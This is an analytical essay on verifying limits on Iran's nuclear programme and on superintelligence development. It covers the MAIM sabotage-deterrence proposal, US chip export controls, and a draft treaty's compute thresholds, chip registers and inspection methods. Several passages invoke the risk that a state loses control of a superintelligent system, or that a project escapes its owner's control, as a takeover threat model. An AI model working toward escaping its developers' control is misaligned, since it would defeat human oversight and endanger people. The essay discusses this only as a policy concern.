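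The four Western powers answer that Iran cannot suspend a safeguards agreement on its own, and that no technical obstacle keeps inspectors out. The Jewish Press editorial *Debunking Iran's Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026) goes further and calls transparency the best protection against attack. The legal point is sound, since the agreement has no exception for war. But it is hard to accept that transparency protects Iran after June 2025, when Israel bombed plants that inspectors were visiting almost every day. Still, fear of attack may not be Iran's only reason for refusing inspections. It also gains from the uncertainty, because its rivals must allow for a bomb programme that may not exist.

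### Did inspection work, or only pressure?

On one reading, the deal worked until the United States ended sanctions relief while Iran was complying. The limits held for more than three years, including a year after the American withdrawal, and inspectors could see each breach as it happened. By June 2025 Iran had almost 9,900 kilograms of enriched uranium, while the deal had allowed roughly 200.

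The other reading is that the limits merely postponed the problem and that Iran responded only to pressure. The centrifuge limit would have lapsed in January 2026 and the limits on enrichment and stockpiles in 2031. President Obama acknowledged in 2015 that breakout time might shrink almost to zero in the deal's last years. Sanctions had also helped bring Iran into negotiations. Iran's failure to explain old uranium traces suggests that it never meant to account fully for its past work.

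The expiry dates were a weakness, but they did not justify giving up the limits in 2018, when the main ones still had eight to thirteen years to run. The United States then tried pressure without a deal. Iran had broken every main enrichment limit by the end of 2019, when the pressure was near its height, though defenders of the policy point out that Iran's largest advances came after Trump left office in 2021, when oil sales to China recovered. Sanctions seem to have worked best when Iran could get them lifted by complying.

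### When the punisher can leave

The deal had a detailed procedure for punishing Iran but almost nothing to hold the United States to its commitments. The text described its nuclear measures as voluntary, and the Senate never approved it as a treaty, so a new president could end American participation alone. Iran could complain to the Joint Commission, but its only real remedy was to stop complying, which exposed it to further punishment.

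This weakens deterrence, as the earlier formula for false alarms shows when applied to a state that other governments may punish even though it complies. With a gain of 10 and a penalty of 30, the required chance of detection rises from 0.25 to about 0.63 if the state's leaders think there is an even chance that sanctions will return whatever they do. If they are sure sanctions will return, the required chance is 1, and they would lose nothing by cheating even under perfect inspection.

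Military strikes raise the same difficulty, because a state has less reason to stay within a limit if it expects to be attacked whether or not it complies. In November, Iran, Russia and China made the full return of inspectors conditional on an end to the attacks and credible guarantees against new ones, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026). The United States would struggle to convince Iran's leaders of such a guarantee, because it left the last agreement while Iran was complying and has since attacked twice around the time of negotiations.

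## Mutual Assured AI Malfunction: deterring an AI breakout by sabotage

In March 2025, three months before the first strikes on Iran's enrichment plants, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states would treat a rival's most dangerous AI projects in much the same way. Dan Hendrycks directs the research non-profit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplies training data. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which a state that bids aggressively for sole dominance in AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds.

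### Why rivals might attack

The argument starts from superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If only one state had it, that state could develop new weapons much faster than anyone else, and might find a way to neutralise its rivals' nuclear forces. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, adds that promises of peaceful use would not reassure those rivals. Allies would have reason to object too, because the state might lose control of the system.

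Hendrycks and Khoja think the most plausible route to such dominance is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research and development fully autonomously. They also think such a project would be easy to attack. It would need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Most laboratories have poor security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

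If all this is right, MAIM does not require a treaty. Hendrycks and colleagues describe it as the leading AI powers' current situation, since they can already threaten each other's projects without anyone's permission.

The possible attacks form an escalation ladder, from spying and covert sabotage through open cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, in summarising the argument, mentions strikes on the energy infrastructure that data centres depend on. At the top of the ladder are threats against targets unrelated to AI. Starting low lets a state show its resolve and gives the other side a chance to back down.

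Several critics doubt that governments see the situation this way. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, asks why nobody yet observes threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI progress, apart from export controls. Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research institute, reports in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that American officials assume they can stay ahead, and that most Chinese experts expect a gradual contest in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that attitudes will change as the stakes become clearer. They add that intelligence agencies and cyber commands already spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it as part of their normal work.

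Analysts also disagree about whether AI could give one state a decisive advantage. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubt it because the United States and China are probably only months apart. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so that no single moment offers total dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a gap of months into a decisive one. Nobody can settle this yet, but deterrence may not depend on the answer. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, point out that a government might attack because it believed a decisive advantage was coming, even if no such advantage was technically possible.

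### Losing the project as a penalty

MAIM works mainly by denial, making the forbidden project fail, whereas sanctions punish a state even if its project succeeds. Critics at RAND, led by Iskander Rehman, objected that denial may be a weak deterrent here, because a state that halts its own AI development loses the programme just as it would through sabotage.

The formula from the earlier section supports them. Suppose a successful project would be worth 1,000 to a state, and sabotage would cost it only the 20 it had already spent. The chance of detection and successful sabotage would then have to reach 1,000/1,020, or 98 per cent, before stopping became the better choice.

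Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a state that races anyway. The state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would leave less for research. It might also choose safer methods if rivals reserved their worst sabotage for a recursion. A state that hardened its data centres while refusing every request for transparency would also reveal its intentions. These are reasonable grounds for thinking the threat would slow a rival down, but a state that expects the project to bring it lasting dominance might still go ahead.

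### Seeing the project

Jason Ross Arnold's main criticism of deterrence by sabotage, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), is that a government can sabotage only what it can find. He thinks chips, compute and data centres are important but incomplete signs of progress, because new algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from data may matter as much. His example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model of January 2025 needed much less money and infrastructure than leading American models. According to Arnold, it surprised senior officials in two American administrations.

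A government could therefore miss a real breakthrough or mistake an ordinary project for a dangerous one. Arnold imagines American analysts seeing China stockpile advanced chips for a national cloud service and concluding that the country is racing for superintelligence. A government might also read a company's research as a state programme. Patell and Guest cite evidence that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, as an extension of American state power.

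High stakes make such mistakes more dangerous. Suppose a state that attacks successfully loses 50 through retaliation and reduced trade, whether or not its suspicion is correct, and would lose 1,000 if it failed to stop a real bid for dominance. Attacking is then the better choice whenever the chance of a real bid is above 5 per cent. But if a state attacked each time it thought the chance was just over 5 per cent, about nineteen in twenty of its attacks would hit a project that was not a bid for dominance.

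Watching a rival more closely has its own risks. Arnold notes that a state spying to learn how close a rival is to superintelligence can also steal the rival's methods for getting there. A state that fears sabotage also has strong reasons to hide its work or spread false information about it. China's closed political system makes its laboratories harder to infiltrate, although Chinese companies release many of their models openly.

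Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility raises the odds of conflict but say this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They are right that governments would be suspicious anyway, but a standing threat of sabotage gives each side another reason for secrecy. It could therefore make the problem worse unless the two sides also agreed on ways to inspect each other's projects.

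### Agreeing on a trigger

Hendrycks and Khoja's clearest red line is an intelligence recursion, in which a huge fleet of AI systems engineers the next generation without human direction. MIRI considers this much too late, because by then a state might be very close to a decisive weapon and other states would have almost no margin for error.

It is also hard to say when a recursion begins. AI systems take over research gradually, and a state could increase their share in small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack. According to MIRI, moving the red line back to the abilities that make a recursion possible does not solve this. A model built to be better at programming will probably be better at AI research too, developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and they can add to its abilities after training. A foreign government would have to judge all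 this from outside. The RAND critics also saw no obvious threshold for an attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that deterrence does not require a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure might bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival seems eager to test the limit. Laws likewise use vague words such as "reasonable". States could start with a rough line and clarify it in talks, and if the talks failed, a mild act of sabotage would show a rival that it had gone too far.

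The comparison with cyberattacks helps less than it seems to, because a rival may not know whether forbidden AI research has happened at all. Everyone would notice if a cyberattack shut down the American power grid, so the only uncertainty is how much damage would bring a response. A mild act of sabotage could also be ambiguous, because engineers who see a training run fail may blame a software bug.

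### Acting in time

The window for sabotage closes once the project can protect itself or its owner can retaliate overwhelmingly. Rehman, Mazarr and their RAND colleague Karl Mueller warned that a side that reached superintelligence before being attacked could then prevent an attack. Some forecasters think a recursion could move too quickly for rivals to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would leave rivals plenty of time.

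Even a few months might not be enough. If a recursion took six months, and intelligence agencies needed three to become confident it was under way, leaders would have three months to try covert sabotage, see whether it had worked and decide whether to go further. A government that expected the recursion to take six weeks could not escalate one step at a time. It would have to start with more severe measures or attack before the evidence was clear.

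The fear of running out of time could also spread from one side to the other. Arnold describes a spiral in which a state close to superintelligence expects an attack and so considers striking first. Its rival knows this and considers striking even earlier. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that transparency could let states enforce earlier red lines with wider safety margins.

### Damage that lasts

MIRI's team doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a project. Developers monitor training closely and regularly save copies of the model, so they can return to an earlier copy if they notice tampering. MIRI also cites Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010 but probably affected only 11 per cent of the machines it could have reached. If a similar attack disabled 11 per cent of the chips in a ninety-day training run, and the rest kept working normally, the run would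 take about eleven days longer.

This fits the wider record. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, finds that publicly known cyber operations have largely fallen short of strategic expectations. He attributes this mainly to a shortage of human experts and expects AI to ease that shortage, so future attacks may do more damage. AI might also help defenders repair their systems.

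Physical strikes could do more, but the RAND critics argued that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja have a better case for the largest projects, since a few enormous data centres are easier to destroy than an entire industry. But a state that took the threat seriously would have a strong incentive to spread its computing over more sites. Hendrycks and Khoja say this would take money and time, but the attacker would then have to hit more targets.

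MIRI also reports that players representing the United States and China in two tabletop exercises commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both sides but didn't stop them. Because MIRI wants to prevent superintelligence altogether, it treats this as evidence that sabotage fails. The result is more encouraging for someone who mainly fears a monopoly. If one country is four months ahead, a three-month delay removes most of its lead, though the same delay would matter little if the lead were three years. But continual sabotage would do little to reduce the risk that one side eventually loses control of its system.

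### Keeping the conflict limited

If sabotaging the project is not enough, a state may have to threaten something else that its rival values. MIRI argues that this would turn MAIM from deterrence by denial into deterrence by punishment, which is usually less stable and more likely to escalate. A blackout that stopped a training run might also shut down hospitals, and a missile strike on an American or Chinese data centre would be an attack on a nuclear power's territory.

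To reduce some of these dangers, the MAIM proposal calls for building data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and agreeing in advance on the steps of the ladder. Hendrycks and Khoja reject the RAND critics' description of the threat as "unilateral and coercive". In their view, the state that seeks total dominance is the aggressor, and sabotage is self-defence. The target of the sabotage is unlikely to accept that description, particularly if it thinks its rival has misread the evidence.

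Mazarr calls the likely result "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". He also argues that MAIM reverses the logic of mutual assured destruction, the form of nuclear deterrence it is named after. Nuclear deterrence held because each side could survive a first strike and retaliate, so neither gained by going first, whereas under MAIM states threaten to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge this difference but think critics make too much of it. They say MAIM does not depend on retaliation, or even on the victim knowing who attacked it, and only has to last for some years until states can move to something more stable.

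Mazarr instead proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and make their societies and AI systems harder to disrupt. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also propose deterring conflict by making the AI industry more resilient.

Resilience conflicts with MAIM, which needs each side's projects to stay vulnerable. It reduces the temptation to strike first, but it also protects a project that really is a bid for dominance or is about to escape its owner's control. Which approach is better depends largely on how suddenly superintelligence would arrive and how decisive it would be. If Mazarr is right that it will arrive gradually, resilience seems much safer. If a recursion could produce overwhelming power in a few months, governments would probably want to keep some ability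 to interrupt it and to have a better way of knowing when they should.

### A threat that needs inspectors

Hendrycks and Khoja want inspection as well. They write that minimal forms of MAIM need no new treaty but that "more stable forms include verification and enforcement". They mention chips that report their location and AI-assisted inspections of data centres. Such inspections could help a government distinguish a dangerous project from a data centre that runs consumer services.

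On their account, the threat of sabotage might lead governments to open their data centres, which they have little reason to do now. MIRI's team finds this circular. Rivals would demand inspection by threatening to attack anyone who crosses the red line, but without inspection they could not tell who had crossed it. MIRI suggests that they would have to make a threat unrelated to AI instead, and that transparency obtained through such blackmail would need careful checking.

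There may be a way out of this circle. The United States and the Soviet Union relied on satellites to verify arms control in 1972 and added inspectors in 1987. Rivals in AI might likewise begin by watching large data centres, which are visible from space, and then ask for access to the ones that seem most suspicious. But the two governments accepted inspectors as part of a treaty that gave both of them something they wanted. A state that expects inspection data to help its rival choose targets has a good reason to refuse inspectors, as Iran did after the strikes on its plants.

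MIRI would move the red line to a much earlier stage, such as producing advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centres. Other governments could monitor these activities more easily than research, but the earlier line would delay some of AI's benefits. The draft treaty in the next section takes this approach and adds enforcement clauses.

### Cutting off the supply of chips

Refusing to sell chips is much milder than sabotage, and the United States has already done it to China. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and of the machines needed to make them. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, then made slower versions for Chinese customers, and a year later the department restricted those too.

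The controls seem to have made compute scarcer in China. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. In 2025 Epoch AI, a research group, found that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in the AI supercomputers that the group could identify, and China had about 15 per cent. American companies would probably have been ahead even without the controls, because they invest more. The survey may also have missed machines that Chinese owners have not disclosed.

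Many chips reached China anyway. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into the country in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because little was known about where the chips went after Nvidia sold them. Chinese companies could also legally rent advanced chips in data centres abroad.

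Chinese developers found substitutes as well. DeepSeek trained the model behind R1 on about 2,000 of Nvidia's slower chips. Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, linked 384 of its own processors into a system that can outperform Nvidia's 72-chip system on some measures, though it uses several times as much electricity. But Huawei could not make many chips. Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce Department official, told Congress in June 2025 that it would produce at most 200,000 AI chips that year.

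American policy then became less consistent. In April 2025 the government blocked sales of the H20, the chip Nvidia was then making for China, and in July it said sales could resume. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 per cent of the proceeds. An H200 has about the same processing power as an H100 and more than six times that of an H20. Under rules published in January 2026, the Commerce Department would review applications case by case, and shipments of a chip to China could not exceed half the volume sold in the United States.

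The Chinese government had discouraged companies from using Nvidia's H20 chips, partly to support domestic chipmakers. In February 2026 Nvidia reported that the United States had approved small quantities of H200s for China, but that the company had earned no revenue from them and did not know whether China would let them in.

China also showed that it could retaliate. In April 2025, during a dispute mainly over tariffs, it began to require licences for exports of several rare earths. These metals are used in powerful magnets, and some foreign car factories soon ran short of them. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, linked the return of H20 sales to a deal over the magnets. In October China announced much wider controls. After Trump met Xi Jinping late that month, China suspended the new controls for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that would have extended its export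 restrictions to many subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

### What chip controls can still threaten

A great power suffers less from an embargo if it can find substitutes, and its rival is less willing to impose the embargo if the great power can retaliate. In the earlier example, with a gain of 10 and a loss of 30, a 0.25 chance of detection and punishment was enough to deter a violation. If substitutes cut the loss to 10, the chance has to be 0.50, but the rival's fear of losing access to rare earths would probably reduce the actual chance.

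Threatening to keep existing controls in place also fails to deter cheating if China is subject to them whether or not it limits its AI development, as with the sanctions on Iran. The United States could instead threaten to tighten the controls, for example by ending the maintenance of foreign chipmaking machines in China or restricting the rental of chips abroad. It could also lift some controls in return for a limit on AI and threaten to reimpose them, much as the 2015 deal with Iran did with sanctions.

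This second approach would give China the means for a breakout. Chips keep working after exports stop, so if China imported 500,000 H200s and then broke the agreement, a new embargo would leave it with all of them. The threat would be much stronger if inspectors knew where the chips were and could confirm that nobody was using them for forbidden training. The United States granted the 2026 licences without any agreed limit on Chinese AI, so it gave up some bargaining power in return for a share of Nvidia's sales.

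Chip controls may do more to slow a breakout than to deter one. If efficiency stayed the same, a training run that takes 90 days on 10,000 H100s would take 180 days on 5,000. The other parties would have three more months to notice the run and respond.

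## A draft treaty against superintelligence: counting and inspecting chips

Export controls reduce the number of chips a rival can buy, but they don't show how it uses them. In November 2025, four members of MIRI's governance team published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty that would cover both the number of chips and their use. They propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence until developers can build it safely, which might take decades. They mainly fear that people would lose control of such a system and that it would wipe out humanity. They argue that even a 10 per cent chance of this would justify a halt, though they accept that governments do not yet have the political will for one.

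The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which would decide by consensus and could admit other members later. A Coalition Technical Body under the Council would coordinate inspections and keep the registers, much as the IAEA's staff do for nuclear material. Its director-general could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

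Any unauthorised AI development beyond the limits would count as an attempt to build superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to prove what the developer intended. Proving intent is often the hard part of an accusation under the Biological Weapons Convention.

### Where the limits lie

The draft sets four main limits on computing:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP.
- Nobody may use more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further.
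- Any training run above 10^22 FLOP needs approval in advance, and inspectors may monitor it.
- Any linked or co-located set of AI chips with more processing power than 16 H100s must be in a declared and monitored facility.

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they limit training compute instead. Their ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is about a third of the compute DeepSeek used to train V3, a model they describe as near the state of the art in August 2025. They set the ceiling low because nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a dangerous model and because training methods will probably improve before any treaty takes effect.

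The limit on further training deals with models that already exist. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had published the weights of many of them. Governments cannot recall those weights, but they can try to stop anyone from using large amounts of compute to improve them.

The 16-chip limit comes from a calculation. In the low-precision arithmetic that Scher and colleagues assume, an H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations a second, and they expect training to achieve half of that. Sixteen chips then perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so they need

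10^22 / (1.6 × 10^16) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or about a week, to reach the monitoring threshold, and

10^24 / (1.6 × 10^16) ≈ 63 million seconds, or two years, to reach the ban.

The owner of an unregistered cluster could therefore train small models, but a forbidden run would be very slow. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so hobbyists would rarely exceed the threshold by accident.

Other proposals set the threshold for a ban much higher. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the draft with three of them. One would ban training runs above 10^25 FLOP, and the other two would ban runs above 10^27 FLOP.

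The draft also restricts research, because better methods have cut the compute needed to reach a given ability by about two-thirds each year. Parties would have to stop or closely monitor work that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, that lets developers train it outside monitored sites, or that improves AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, could continue.

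### Registering the chips

Each government would have 120 days to find and register every cluster on its territory above the 16-chip limit. The register would list the location, type and number of the chips, with serial numbers where they exist, and governments would update it at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction.

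Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. The owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a shared building and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

Governments would find the chips through compulsory reporting, sales records, electricity data, interviews with technicians, and searches. Scher and colleagues would have monitoring begin on the first day at sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, by day ten at those with more than 1,000, and by day 100 at those with more than 100. They expect the smallest clusters to take up to two years, which conflicts with the treaty's own deadline of 120 days. Some governments would probably miss that deadline without meaning to cheat, much as the United States and Russia missed their deadlines for chemical weapons.

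Tracking new chips is easier because few companies make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC produces around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest features, and two or three firms make most of the fast memory that AI chips need. Inspectors would follow each chip from the factory to its declared site, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The Council could also cap yearly production to prevent countries from stockpiling chips for a later breakout.

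The rules for chipmaking machines are stricter than those for chips. An AI chip is useful for only a few years, but a country that left the treaty could keep making chips in its factories long afterward, so both the United States and China would have to consent to the sale of such machines. China's growing chip industry would also need inspectors. Taiwan could hardly sign as a state because China claims it, so Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement for its nuclear plants, which the IAEA inspects under an agreement that also includes the United States.

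### Checking what declared chips are doing

A company that wanted to train a model with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would first submit its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would have to confirm that the run used only techniques on an approved list and approve it in writing. The technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities.

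Most declared chips would be running existing models for customers, which the draft allows. Inspectors would have to make sure that none were secretly training a new model. Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting, in which the data centre records every job, inspectors verify the records, and the owner shows that the remaining chip time is too short for a violation.

The draft's low threshold makes inspection demanding. A forbidden run takes about 280,000 chip-hours at the speed Scher and colleagues assume. A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a thirty-day month, so inspectors would have to account for about 96 per cent of them to rule out a single forbidden run. At a site with 100,000 H100s, the figure rises to 99.6 per cent. The IAEA has the same trouble with measurement errors at large plutonium plants.

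Inspectors could check the records by rerunning a sample of the declared jobs on computers that both sides trust, but neither side yet has a computing centre that the other would trust with its secrets. Suppose a data centre declares 1,000 jobs in a month and 20 of the descriptions are false. Rerunning 50 jobs chosen at random would give inspectors about a 64 per cent chance of exposing at least one false description, and rerunning 100 would raise that to about 88 per cent.

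Another method relies on chips exchanging much more data when they train a model together than when they run a finished one. Inspectors could connect chips in groups and give each group only a slow link to the outside, fast enough to carry users' text but too slow for several groups to train a model together. Scher and Thiergart think this would require physical access and only minor changes to existing equipment, but no access to the owner's code. Their example is a group of 128 chips. But by the draft's figures, 128 H100s could finish a forbidden training run on their own in about three months, so inspectors would need smaller groups or additional checks.

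Baker and colleagues group the possible methods into six layers. Any layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance by itself, and several together would cover each other's weaknesses.

| Layer | How it would work | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips keep a protected record of their work | Needs research, and some chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | Needs research, but might fit existing chips |
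| Sensors | Meters check whether power use and similar readings match the declared work | Needs research, but might fit existing chips |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Could start soon |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepts and cyber operations | Already in use for other treaties |

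The three layers that depend on people are the closest to ready, but nobody knows how well they would work. If each caught half of all secret projects and their failures were independent, together they would catch about 88 per cent. Their failures would probably not be independent, because a loyal and carefully chosen staff would defeat both the whistleblower programme and the interviews. Baker and colleagues think a competent state could get around the three technical layers until researchers have made substantial progress. They studied violations that use thousands of chips for several months, but a project with 1,000 chips could break the draft's ban in twelve days.

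Until the technology improves, inspectors would have to rely on physical access. They could live at the site, watch it with tamper-proof cameras, and have the chips switched off whenever they could not tell what they were being used for. Scher and Thiergart likewise argue that physical access can often replace technology that does not exist yet. This should work at a commercial data centre, at some cost to its owner. It would be much harder at military and intelligence sites, where the draft allows foreign inspectors less access and relies more on automated checks, which gives a government that wants to cheat good reason to do it there.

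### Finding sites that nobody declared

IAEA inspectors in Iraq checked the declared buildings at Tuwaitha correctly but missed the enrichment plant at Al Tarmiya. A chip treaty could fail in the same way. Koopmanschap and Barten divide its verification into three tasks: keeping declared sites within the rules, making sure all new chips go to declared sites, and finding existing chips held elsewhere. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the compute needed for a violation falls. Inspectors can cut the power to a declared site they do not understand, and governments can close a factory whose chips they cannot track, but neither can act against a site they have not found.

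Larger data centres are much easier to find. One with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment, which satellites can usually see. In one test on satellite pictures, an automated classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their figure of 10,000 rests on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller ones.

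There are also many more small data centres than large ones. By one estimate, between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, while 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100s. Inspectors could visit all of the first group within a reasonable time, but they could hardly do the same for the second.

The next table sets the visibility of undeclared sites, as Koopmanschap and Barten judge it, beside the training times that Scher and colleagues calculate.

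| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Can others find it if nobody hides it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | Under 3 hours | Yes |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | About a day | Mostly |
| 1,000 | Under 3 hours | 12 days | Much harder |
| 100 | About a day | 4 months | Very unlikely from outside |
| 16 | A week | 2 years | Not assessed |

Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a government could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think a site at the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

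Tracking chip ownership narrows the search. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think more work could reduce the untraced remainder to around a million, which would still be enough for a hundred sites of 10,000 chips each. Most of the untraced chips presumably belong to ordinary businesses, but rivals preparing to give up their own AI projects would want better evidence.

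A ban at 10^24 FLOP is therefore far too strict to verify by outside observation. A hidden site with 1,000 chips would be hard to find and could break the ban in less than two weeks. Outside observation is much better suited to verifying a ban at 10^27 FLOP, because 10,000 hidden chips would take more than three years to reach that limit. But that limit is a thousand times higher and would allow models that Scher and colleagues consider much too dangerous.

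If inspectors controlled the factories, the hidden stock of chips could not grow, and the chips in it would wear out or become obsolete within several years. The treaty would therefore be most vulnerable at the beginning, when the two sides trust each other least.

### Checking a ban on research

In June 2026, the treaty's lead author returned to its limits on research in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026). The paper lists 28 possible ways to check compliance with them and leaves open which research governments should ban. According to a colleague's analysis that Scher cites, researchers had developed about half of the innovations behind DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3 with less computing power than eight H100s provide. The draft treaty would not require anyone to register a cluster that small.

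The task is less hopeless for two reasons. First, ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need many more chips to test them. Second, perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the most capable models, and most of them would probably stop if such work became a crime. Scher guesses informally that total effort would fall to 1–10 per cent of its earlier level.

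Inspectors could also look for the results of secret research. Because they would review the code of every large training run at a declared site, they might notice a method that nobody had published or approved. This would make it risky to apply a secret discovery on the largest computers but would not stop anyone from using it at a hidden site.

Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies are the best way to find secret projects. Governments could set up reporting channels quickly. He suggests rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. At declared laboratories, he favours software that screens code and flags possible violations. Foreign inspectors would still need proof that the software had screened everything.

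The Soviet biological programme is a discouraging precedent for relying on informants, since it ran for more than fifteen years before a senior defector exposed its scale. A secret AI project could involve far fewer people. If AI systems took over most of the research, as Scher expects, even fewer people would know about the project, and only the chips would be left to find. Inspection supports the research ban less than any of the draft's other limits. Scher is uncertain overall how well governments could verify such a ban, and he warns that they could misuse some of the methods for political repression.

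### What would follow a violation

Koopmanschap and Barten cover detection but not the response, which the draft treaty describes in some detail. A government with a concern would write to the other party, which would have 36 hours to acknowledge the letter and five days to explain itself. If the explanation was unsatisfactory, the Executive Council could order a challenge inspection. The host would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. If the Council found a violation, it could impose extra monitoring, require the violator to give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend force.

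All these decisions need consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of its own territory and a finding against itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives the accused state no such veto. A veto would look suspicious, as North Korea's refusal did in 1993, but it would leave the accuser without evidence from the site. The draft partly makes up for this by giving both countries everything the technical body learns and letting each run its own verification.

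The draft's strongest response requires no vote. Any party with "credible evidence" that someone is building superintelligence or is about to try could take what the draft calls Protective Actions, which include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes. Except in an emergency, it should first try milder measures such as trade restrictions. It would have to keep the action proportionate, publish its purpose and targets, and stop once the threat had ended. The other parties would promise not to retaliate against a measured action or treat it as aggression. The Council would review each action afterwards, but a Council member that had taken the action could block any criticism.

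These clauses put the threat behind MAIM into a treaty and add inspectors, who could make mistaken attacks less likely. But the clauses also make inspection more dangerous for the state that accepts it. Scher and colleagues note that gathering chips in known places would make them easier to disable. Each government would tell its rival where its main AI computers are, under a treaty that lets the rival bomb them. The largest sites are already visible from space, so the register would mainly expose smaller and more sensitive ones.

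The promise not to retaliate is probably worth little between nuclear powers, for the reason Acheson gave against Baruch's penalties.

Force also matters because inspection cannprevent an open breakout. If a government expelled the inspectors from a site with 100,000 H100s, it could exceed the treaty's training limit of 10^24 FLOP in under three hours. A run a thousand times larger would take about four months. Nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would need, so the other parties could not be sure how long they had to respond. Scher and colleagues considered having all AI chips destroyed, after which a breakout might take a decade or more. They decided to keep the chips because existing AI is useful, accepting that the other parties would have much less time to respond.

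A party could also leave lawfully, as North Korea claimed to do. The draft requires a year's notice, compared with three months under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. During that year the departing state would have to disable its registered clusters and chipmaking machines or send them abroad under supervision. A state leaving to build superintelligence would have little reason to comply unless it feared an attack. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty and mention stronger arrangements, such as remote switches that would let each side turn off the other's chips.

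How much punishment the treaty needs depends on how dangerous leaders think superintelligence is. Suppose a government values a successful project at 1,000 and a catastrophe at −10,000. If it puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent, the project is worth 0.9 × 1,000 − 0.1 × 10,000 = −100, and the government would comply without any threat of punishment. If it puts the chance at 5 per cent, the project is worth 450. If being caught meant losing the project and suffering a penalty of 150, the chance of detection and punishment would have to reach 75 per cent to deter the government.

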